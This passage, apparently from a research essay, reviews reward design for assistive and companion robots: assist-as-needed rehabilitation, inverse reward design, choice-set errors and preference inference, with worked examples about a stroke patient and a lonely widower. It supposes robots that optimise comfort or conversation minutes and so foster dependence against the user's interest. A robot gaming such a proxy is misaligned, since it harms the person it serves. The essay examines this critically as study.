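more assistance → less challenge → less motivation → less effort → less recovery

more assistance → more motivation → more effort → more recovery

more assistance → larger, faster movements → more sensation from the limb → more recovery

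The first route depends on how hard the exercises are to begin with, because patients get bored when exercises are too easy and frustrated when they are too hard. Reducing the challenge can therefore raise motivation at first and then lower it. Balasubramanian cites evidence that assistance increases motivation even when researchers account for how often patients succeed. He expects boredom to replace this benefit eventually, but calls that a hypothesis.

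Experiments or observations support the model's links from assistance to motivation, from motivation to effort and from effort to recovery. The sensory route is still hypothetical, and Balasubramanian says that the model as a whole needs testing. The model is therefore useful for planning experiments, but therapists can't yet use it to work out how much force a particular patient needs.

His group also combined the few studies that compared robotic assistance with unassisted training and controlled for other differences. Assistance reduced the patients' movement impairments by about 0.4 standard deviations. This is a worthwhile benefit if it holds up, but the studies included only about 300 people and their results varied widely. We also can't tell from the average when more help starts to do harm.

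Results for robotic arm therapy as a whole are more modest. Balasubramanian cites a meta-analysis of 90 trials with about 2,500 people, which found an improvement of about two points on the Fugl-Meyer scale, a standard measure of impairment after a stroke. The gain did not extend to practical abilities such as lifting and carrying objects. So even a clinical score can be an imperfect proxy for what patients want from therapy.

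The best amount of help may depend on how severe the impairment is. In the nine-person study, the more severely impaired patients recovered better when they performed well, not when they made larger errors. Letting them struggle might therefore be the wrong approach, although it could suit someone with a mild impairment who has begun to rely on the machine.

Help outside therapy can also affect recovery. Casadio and colleagues describe a computer model in which a person recovering from a stroke chooses which arm to use according to how well each has worked before. If the weak arm gets enough use, it improves, and the person chooses it more often. If use falls below a threshold, the person uses the arm less and less, and earlier gains fade. Results from therapy that forces patients to use the weak arm are consistent with such a threshold, but the model can't be used to find the threshold for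 a particular patient.

Anna's feeding robot could either wait or serve her, and the right choice may depend mainly on whether she still uses her weak arm enough during the rest of the day. Being fed at dinner might do her little harm if she practises every morning, but it could take her below the threshold if dinner is the main time she uses the arm. The model did not include a feeding robot, so this application is an inference, but it shows why the robot can't judge its help from the meal alone.

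### Looking for a better measure

Engineers are still trying to keep robotic assistance from masking a drop in the user's effort. In *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, Kim, Moon and Choi (2026) built a controller with two settings, one that scales the robot's assistance and one that scales the influence of the user's own force. The controller adjusts both many times a second, weighing accuracy, the user's participation and the amount of assistance.

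In the first experiment, a healthy participant followed a circular path while deliberately contributing too little effort, then an appropriate amount, then too much. The mechanical work done by the robot fell from 1.48 joules to 0.27 and then to −0.15, meaning that it slightly resisted the movement in the last case. The controller could therefore respond to large, deliberate changes in effort.

A second experiment compared the new controller with two older ones. All three received the same artificial force signal, in which the user's contribution dropped to 45 per cent for ten seconds. The new controller calculated that the user was supplying 28 per cent of the combined force, compared with 60 and 54 per cent for the older ones. Kim and colleagues consider the low figure an advantage because it reveals the user's loss of effort, which a small tracking error could otherwise hide.

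That is a reasonable aim, but the figure partly reflects the controller's own settings. When the simulated effort fell, the controller gave the user's force less influence and increased its assistance. It detected the slacking but still compensated for it. The force signal was also fixed in advance, so nobody could respond to the robot by trying harder or easing off further. The test can't show whether patients would slack less, and Kim and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

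Rewarding a robot for the patient's effort doesn't solve the whole problem either, because the robot could increase that effort by resisting every movement, even when the patient was exhausted. A designer might limit fatigue, reward successful movements and penalise assistance, but would then have to choose the weights, as Emken and colleagues had to choose λ.

Reinkensmeyer would like a measure much closer to recovery itself. Engineers can tune a walking exoskeleton because the wearer's energy use responds within minutes. Rehabilitation has no equally fast measure, so researchers must run a long and expensive trial to learn whether a change in training helped. He imagines a "moonshot technology", a sensor that could detect early signs of lasting, beneficial changes in the brain, allowing a robot to adjust its training as the patient practised. The sensor's readings would still be a proxy,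 and researchers would have to check that they continued to predict recovery once robots were optimising for them.

### From movement error to comfort

These results plausibly extend to comfort-based rewards. Exertion is often unpleasant and failure is frustrating, and more help can reduce both immediately, while the harm from lost practice comes later. A reward based on momentary comfort also lacks the λ term that makes Emken's robot reduce its help. Unless the designer adds something similar, nothing in the reward leads the robot to withdraw help that still makes the user more comfortable.

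A comfort-based robot could also help with small imperfections that need no correction. Emken's first controller kept helping because it treated normal variation in walking as error, and a robot that responded to Anna's every grimace would likewise take over the spoon too soon. A designer could have the robot ignore brief discomfort, but choosing how much to ignore is harder for a facial expression than for step height.

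However, the studies of robot arms found that people don't always enjoy being helped. Too little challenge is also boring, so a satisfaction measure that captured pride, control and boredom could lead a robot to help less. The case that rewarding satisfaction leads to help that weakens users is strongest when the reward measures physical ease over a few seconds, and much weaker when it measures the user's considered judgement after a week of practice.

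A penalty on help isn't always appropriate either. It makes little sense if practice can't restore lost ability. Even someone who could recover may reasonably decide that half an hour of practice a day is enough and want full assistance at dinner. The value of λ then depends on the user's aims, so the designer can't determine it from movement data.

### Companionship and loneliness

Companion robots may cause a similar problem by relieving loneliness. Suppose Tom, a widower, has a robot whose reward is the number of minutes he spends talking to it. His loneliness is unpleasant, but it might prompt him to ring his sister or go to choir practice, much as movement error prompts a patient to adjust. If the robot relieves his loneliness every evening, he could enjoy their conversations throughout and yet make less effort to see people, and his friendships may weaken until he needs the robot more.

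Regular conversation might instead lift Tom's mood and give him the confidence to go back to the choir, just as physical assistance can give a patient a reason to practise. The robot could remind him when rehearsals start. But if he then goes to a two-hour rehearsal instead of talking to the robot, it loses 120 minutes of reward.

Evidence about arms and legs can't show which of these possibilities is correct. Records of use or enjoyment can't either, because both might rise in either case. A useful study would measure use and enjoyment together with loneliness, dependence on the robot and time spent with other people.

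A simple correlation between robot use and loneliness could mislead. Suppose heavy users of a companion robot score 60 out of 100 for loneliness at the start and 55 after three months, while light users go from 40 to 38. At the end, the heavy users are 17 points lonelier, although their loneliness has fallen more. Lonelier people may have used the robot more from the beginning. And without a comparison group of people who had no robot, the fall in both groups might have nothing to do with the robot.

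Random assignment would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could give some people a robot that encourages long conversations, some a robot that encourages contact with friends and family, and some no robot. A similar trial with chatbots would be cheaper and could include many more people. Its results would apply only partly to robots, because a machine in someone's living room may become part of daily life in a different way.

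The trial should also test how people manage without the robot. Emken and colleagues switched off the force without warning to see what their walkers could do without it. The nearest equivalent for Tom would be a fortnight without the robot, in which researchers recorded how lonely he felt and whether he got in touch with anyone. Unlike the treadmill test, this could cause real distress, especially to someone who had come to depend on the robot. Tom would need to agree to the break beforehand and be able to end it early.

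## Treating the user's signals as evidence of what they want

Tom's companion robot gets reward for every minute of conversation, so it gets none while he is at choir practice. Its designer could instead make it treat his behaviour as evidence of what he wants. The robot would start with several candidates for the true reward, give each one a probability, and revise the probabilities as it observed him.

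Suppose it gives equal probability to two possibilities: Tom wants its company, or he talks to it only because nobody else is around. If he wants its company, he would go to 20 per cent of rehearsals. If he is just filling time, he would go to 80 per cent. He then goes to one. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of what he did

Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for filling time and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for wanting the robot's company, so the probability that he is filling time rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. His two hours away no longer count against the robot, and they give it a reason to remind him about next week's rehearsal.

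Ratings, choices and demonstrations can all serve as evidence in this way, as praise did when Ho and colleagues interpreted it as communication. But each calculation needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's wants produce their behaviour. In Tom's case, the model consists of the 20 and 80 per cent figures, and if they are wrong, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion from his evenings out.

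### Inferring what the designer meant

Even the reward formula can count as evidence. A designer usually writes it with certain situations in mind and checks that the robot behaves well in them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should trust the formula only as a guide to good behaviour in those situations. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a formula if it produces good behaviour there:

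P(formula | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is 0, the formula is no evidence of anything.

Suppose the designer of Anna's feeding robot gives it 1 point for every mouthful she eats and tests it only with cool food. The robot first works out that the formula would make it offer food steadily in those tests. It then considers candidates for the true reward. Three of them assign 1 point to a cool mouthful, but assign 2, 1 and −1 to a hot one. Since no test involved hot food, all three give the tested behaviour the same score. The formula is therefore equally likely under each, and their relative probabilities don't change. A candidate that counted every mouthful as harmful would give the tested behaviour a low score and lose probability.

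The robot is sure about cool food and unsure about hot food, although the formula treats them alike. This uncertainty affects what the robot does only if its planning accounts for it. If the three candidates are equally likely, a hot mouthful is worth 0.67 on average, so a robot that maximised the average would serve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot choose the plan with the best worst-case score. The worst case is −1 for hot soup and 0 for waiting, so the robot waits for the soup to cool.

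When a robot plans for the worst case, adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores can change what the robot chooses, even though the differences between those scores stay the same. Suppose the robot can offer soup or bread. Candidate A scores soup at 8 and bread at 4, while candidate B scores soup at 3 and bread at 4. The worst scores are 3 for soup and 4 for bread, so the robot offers bread. Now add 10 to both of B's scores. B still scores bread one point higher than soup, but the worst scores are now 8 for soup and 4 for bread, so the robot offers soup.

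To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure every candidate's scores from a shared reference point, such as the robot's starting position or its average behaviour in training. The training average worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the new situations being similar to those in training. For a care robot, choosing the reference point means deciding what counts as a safe default. A robot crossing a field can usually stay still safely, but a robot feeding Anna can't do so while the spoon is in her mouth.

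The tests used simulated maps where a robot had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer's formula covered dirt, grass and targets, but the new maps also contained lava. A robot that maximised the formula could drive through the lava, while the cautious robot went around it. In another test, two sensors that had always given matching readings began to differ, because one registered lava as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

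The method also worked when the robot had no specific measurement for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square, as long as the formula used those numbers directly. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because it sometimes labelled lava as a target. A robot that sorts Anna's expressions into "content", "neutral" and "unhappy" has a similar weakness, because the classifier has to give her one of those three labels even if she starts to choke.

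The robot's caution also makes it avoid good things that the designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example is a giant pot of gold, and a rehabilitation robot might likewise avoid a useful new exercise. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. They did not test the method on human designers, whose mistakes may be less random than the model assumes.

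Inverse reward design can also recover only what the designer wanted. If the designer had tested pudding-only dinners and been pleased by Anna's smiles, the robot would treat the formula as good evidence that such dinners are fine.

### What the user could have done

A demonstration is evidence of what someone wants only when compared with what else they could have done. Researchers call these options the person's choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, show how a robot arm can misjudge what its user wants by assuming that the user could have demonstrated anything.

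Suppose Anna uses a joystick to teach the arm to carry a cup of coffee. Her control is limited, so she can't hold the cup level, but she can keep its tilt to 20 degrees or let it reach 40. She chooses 20. The robot considers two equally likely possibilities. If keeping the cup upright matters to her, the reward falls by 1 for every 10 degrees of tilt. If it doesn't matter, the reward is always 0. In the human model, she chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(reward).

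If the robot wrongly assumes that her options were 0 and 20 degrees, it calculates

P(20 | upright matters) = e⁻² / (e⁰ + e⁻²) = 0.12

If uprightness doesn't matter, the probability is 0.5, so the robot's belief that it matters falls from 0.5 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.5) = 0.19. With the right options, the same choice raises the belief to 0.64. The table also covers two other assumptions the robot might make.

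| Options the robot assumes | P(20°) if upright matters | P(20°) if it doesn't | Belief that upright matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 20° | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0°, 20° and 40° | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 20° only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20° and 40° (correct) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

More demonstrations make the mistake worse. If Anna shows the robot the same 20-degree tilt five times, its belief that uprightness matters rises to 0.94 when it assumes the right set of options, but falls below 0.001 when it assumes her options were 0 and 20 degrees.

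Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this for users who always choose their best available option. A robot that overestimates what its user can do may become certain of the wrong reward. If it underestimates her, at worst it learns nothing, as in the row with only one option. They conclude that robots should lean towards underestimating.

A robot can't discover all of a user's options just by watching more demonstrations, because people demonstrate what they want, not everything they could do. In one paper's example, a user can either tilt a cup or flip it over, and strongly prefers tilting. Even after 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen a flip is at most 29 per cent. The paper's method therefore generates alternatives that the user could almost certainly have managed. It adds small errors to the user's movement, or looks for similar movements that need fewer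 or steadier joystick commands. The robot then compares the demonstration only with these alternatives.

Ten students tested this by using a joystick with two directions of control to teach a robot arm with seven joints. The equipment prevented them from showing what they meant. The cup tilted when they moved the coffee across the table, and the software added random motion when they stacked a marker. To drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, they needed to rotate the gripper but could control only its position. After three to five demonstrations of each task, the new method estimated the intended reward more accurately than two older ones, and the arm's movements were close to the best possible. The students also rated the new method significantly higher.

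Because the limits were artificial, the researchers knew exactly what the students were trying to do and could check the robot's conclusions. But these limits may not resemble those caused by tremor, fatigue or weakness, which can change during a single demonstration.

The method also assumes that a user's demonstration is close to the best they can do. If Anna could hold the cup level but tilted it to drink, a robot that compared her movement only with clumsier ones would wrongly conclude that she wanted it upright.

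### Which mistakes about options do most harm

A person's choices can be limited by what they notice as well as by physical constraints. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a hypothetical shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright design makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper packet will infer that he likes flashy packaging and paying more.

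They sorted such errors by whether the person had access to the best option, and by whether the robot's list left out options the person had, included options the person lacked, or both. They then simulated 24 cases of each kind on small maps. A simulated person chose the best route available to them, and the robot inferred the reward and planned its own route. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative loss means the mistake happened to help.

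| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's list of options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some added | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so a mistaken list often had no effect on the robot's behaviour. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, including one with a loss of nearly 25. These cases can occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list, because the robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants. This happened with Anna's cup when the robot assumed her options were 0 and 20 degrees.

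Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, since that makes these disasters less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey advise a short one. They found that robots with long lists became overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues' robots tended to be underconfident with them.

The case for a short list seems stronger for assistive arms. Freedman and colleagues mostly drew people's options at random, and a long list did no harm on average when the best option was among them. But someone who steers an arm with a weak hand often can't demonstrate the best option. Adding 40 degrees to the robot's wrong list for Anna's cup improves its belief from 0.19 to 0.26, but the robot still favors the wrong conclusion. The robot could also check its list with her, as Freedman and colleagues propose, for example by asking whether she can hold the cup level.

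### How accurate the human model has to be

No robot will have a perfect model of its user, so it matters how errors in the model affect the reward the robot infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) finds that small errors in the model can lead to small or large errors in the inferred reward, depending on the kind of error.

One theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a joystick to any position. It shows that, whatever human model and data the robot has, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the one the robot infers. The squared error can exceed half of its largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by sharply changing the probabilities of the exact joystick positions in the data and leaving all the others almost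 untouched. The robot learns only from those few positions, but they make up so little of the joystick's range that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes.

Real people are unlikely to deviate from a model in exactly the places a robot happens to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and assumed behaviour

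The divergence is the KL divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. If a more accurate model halves this divergence, the upper bound on the error in the reward also halves.

This guarantee requires data that can identify a single reward. It also requires both the person's behaviour and the model to respond smoothly to changes in the reward, a property called strong log-concavity. The constant c measures the strength of this property. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this intuitive condition.

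The guarantee gives no protection for Anna's cup. A robot that assumes she can choose only 0 or 20 degrees assigns zero probability to a 40-degree tilt, which she would sometimes choose. The KL divergence is then infinite, and so is the limit on the error. By this measure, a mistake about what a disabled user can do is about as large as a modelling error can be, even if it looks like a minor software detail.

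The guarantee also weakens when people plan far ahead. If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the person's is really 0.89, the formula for short-sightedness allows about 18 times as much divergence as it does when the factors are 0.9 and 0.8, even though the gap is 0.1 in both cases.

In simulations of people who didn't plan far ahead or misjudged how the world works, smaller errors in the model of the person went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers gradually shifted from a model of near-perfect play to one that imitated these players, the estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. However, the imitation model pooled data from all ten players, so the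 result doesn't show how well a robot could model one unusual person.

### Users who are still learning what they like

The novices who tried an exoskeleton for the first time clearly did not know what they wanted, although most models of human behavior assume that people do, even if they choose it imperfectly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies how to help such users.

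In a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses between several arms with unknown average payouts and has to balance trying new arms against using the best one so far. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, and the robot, which sees only these suggestions, decides which arm to pull. The person then experiences the payout.

If the person already knows which arm is best and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can pull the most frequently suggested arm. But this strategy can fail permanently if the person is still learning. Suppose Anna's usual straw works well half the time, and a new cup would work well 80 per cent of the time. The cup still has a 20 per cent chance of going badly on her first try. If it does, and she always asks for whatever has worked best so far, she will never ask for the cup again. A robot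 that counts her requests will infer that she prefers the straw and keep giving it to her.

Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can do better by occasionally trying each option, less and less often, and otherwise following the person's most common suggestion. This works as long as the person most often suggests whatever has gone best so far. When they trained robots that could either choose an option themselves or let the person choose, the robots behaved similarly. They tried the options for the person's benefit, watched what the person chose, and then stayed with the apparent favourite.

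The simulations lasted 50 rounds with four arms. Robots with the right model of how the person learned improved results for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. But when the robot assumed that the person already knew the best arm, its help was worse than no help for every learning strategy except one. An incorrect model of learning could also do harm. For people who usually chose the arm with the best record and sometimes chose at random, assistance with the right model improved results by 2.1 points. Assistance reduced their results by 2.2 points when the robot assumed a more sophisticated way of learning, and by 4.0 when it assumed that they already knew the best arm.

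Simulated people who learned better alone were not always easier to help. Some simply repeated whatever had just worked and switched after a failure. They never settled on the best arm, but the robot could infer from each suggestion exactly whether the last payout was good. With assistance, they lost 3.5 points compared with always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 lost by the best strategy without assistance. For Anna, a button for "that went well" might therefore be more useful than a cleverer way of interpreting her face.

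All of these people were simulated, and their tastes never changed as they learned. If a device changed what its user liked, a robot that models only discovery would mistake the change for a discovery. The robot in this model can also override a request to give the person more information. At dinner, it could offer the new cup again and let Anna decide.

### When the user misunderstands the task

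A person may know what they want but be wrong about how the robot or its surroundings work. In *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024), a supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed the switches up.

Suppose Anna's swallowing is weak and she needs thickened drinks. Her daughter believes the thickened drink is in the blue carton, when it is in the red one, and gives the robot a point for serving from the blue. No single reward for choosing a carton can both fit the daughter's belief and keep Anna safe, because the carton her daughter thinks is right is the dangerous one.

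Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that looking for one true reward, as inverse reward design does, makes no sense in such cases. The robot should instead work out the expectations behind the reward, such as that Anna gets a thickened drink and never a thin one. Their example depends on the daughter rewarding the action. If she could reward the outcome and the robot could recognise it, a point for every thickened drink would work in both pictures.

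One method starts from the person's mistaken picture of the task. The robot calculates which states every optimal plan would visit in that picture, since these may be goals, and which states none would visit, since these may be forbidden. It then looks for a plan that would work in the real world, reaching all the possible goals and avoiding all the states that may be forbidden. If it can't find one, it asks questions, such as whether it needs to avoid a certain state.

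On simulated grids of up to 144 squares, the robot needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task, and by design never chose a plan that violated the person's expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but it couldn't ask questions. The results are therefore better evidence about the value of asking than about either method of inference. The simulated person also answered every question correctly, and the robot knew exactly what the person mistakenly believed. In the kitchen, the robot would first have to discover that the daughter had mixed up the cartons.

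### Learning from rankings

Asking questions is practical only if people find them easy to answer. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked people to rank a few of a robot's movements at a time.

The human model treats a ranking of three movements as two choices: the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. At each step, the probability of choosing a movement is proportional to exp(reward). A person whose rewards for the movements are 2, 1 and 0 would rank them in that order 49 per cent of the time and in the reverse order only 2 per cent of the time. A single ranking can therefore shift the robot's beliefs considerably.

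The difficulty is choosing which movements to show users. One existing algorithm picks those whose ranking would be most informative. These movements differ clearly but never improve, so users may feel that the robot is ignoring them. Another algorithm draws new movements from around the ones that users ranked highly. These improve but soon become too similar to tell apart. Dennler and colleagues combined the two algorithms by drawing movements from around the highly ranked ones and then picking those that differ from each other.

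Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 taught a robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught a small social robot to express happiness, sadness and anger through gestures. They spent five minutes with each algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the combined algorithm 5.5 for ease of use, compared with 5.1 and 4.9 for the others, though only the difference from 4.9 was statistically significant. They also felt the robot adapted to them more with this algorithm, and they ranked it highest overall.

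These ratings measure the experience of teaching the robot, not how good the resulting handovers were. In simulations with eight features of movement, the three algorithms estimated preferences about equally well, and the combined one did better than both others only with more features. The real tasks used four and six features, so participants probably preferred the combined algorithm mainly because it showed them better movements along the way, and less because it estimated their preferences better. A pleasant way to answer questions is valuable, especially for someone who will use the robot every day, but feeling understood is itself a proxy for whether the robot has learned what the user wants. The participants also ranked movements by dragging boxes on a screen, which some users of a robot arm could not do.

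### Inferring preferences without asking

In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024) train a robot to learn a person's preferences without asking questions. They use Assistive Gym, a simulator built by Erickson and colleagues. The simulated person cares about spilling and two kinds of force, but the robot doesn't know how much weight the person gives to each. It predicts the person's next movements and, during training, estimates the weights from recordings of their interactions.

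In a feeding task with four sets of preferences, this robot earned an average of 118.7 on the person's own reward, which combined success with comfort. A robot rewarded only for completing the task earned 109.1, and one trained directly on the person's reward earned 116.0. In a bathing task, the new method raised the success rate from 15 to 60 per cent. Predicting movements accounted for most of the improvement in feeding, raising the score to 118.2 on its own. Estimating the preferences added little to the total but greatly reduced spilling.

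Qin and colleagues describe this as improving "user satisfaction", but the satisfaction is a score from the simulator. The robot also had a complete list of what the person might care about, and only the weights were missing. It then maximised the sum of the task reward and its estimated preference reward. That sum was again a proxy, and the robot's uncertainty about the weights no longer gave it a reason to be cautious or to ask.

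### What people want and what is good for them

A robot that treats every signal from the user, including praise, as evidence of what they want has little to gain by provoking those signals, provided that its model of the user accounts for the robot's influence on them. It also has a reason to ask questions, unlike a robot that only maximises smiles.

But these methods aim to find out what someone wants, and Anna may want help that harms her. Suppose she accepts being fed at 16 of 20 dinners. The robot considers two possibilities, that being fed is best for her or that practising with the spoon is. It assumes that she usually chooses what is best for her, so it expects her to accept 80 per cent of the time if being fed is best and 20 per cent if practice is. The odds in favour of feeding her then grow by a factor of

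(0.8 / 0.2)¹⁶ × (0.2 / 0.8)⁴ = 4¹² ≈ 17 million

After less than three weeks of dinners, the robot is practically certain. But Anna might accept help 80 per cent of the time simply because she is tired by the evening, whichever option is better for her in the long run. If the robot modelled her that way, both possibilities would predict her behaviour equally well, the factor would be 1, and no number of dinners would change the robot's beliefs. The data are the same under both models, so the near-certainty comes entirely from the assumption that she chooses what is good for her.

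Evidence from outside the meal can help. Suppose Anna says she wants to live alone again by the summer, and the robot's model assigns a 90 per cent probability to her saying this if practice is best for her, and 30 per cent if being fed is best. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that practice is best rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A therapist's assessment of whether her arm can still recover would also be evidence. But someone has to decide how much weight to give each source relative to what she chooses at the table, and that decision depends on an account of welfare rather than more data about Anna.

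Doubt about whether Anna is choosing well is a reason to talk to her about her choice, not to overrule it. The same applies to doubt about a user's first reactions to an exoskeleton.

It is unknown how well any of these methods would work for someone like Anna, because none of the papers reports a test with disabled users. Their abilities and ways of expressing themselves are often furthest from the assumptions in a standard human model.
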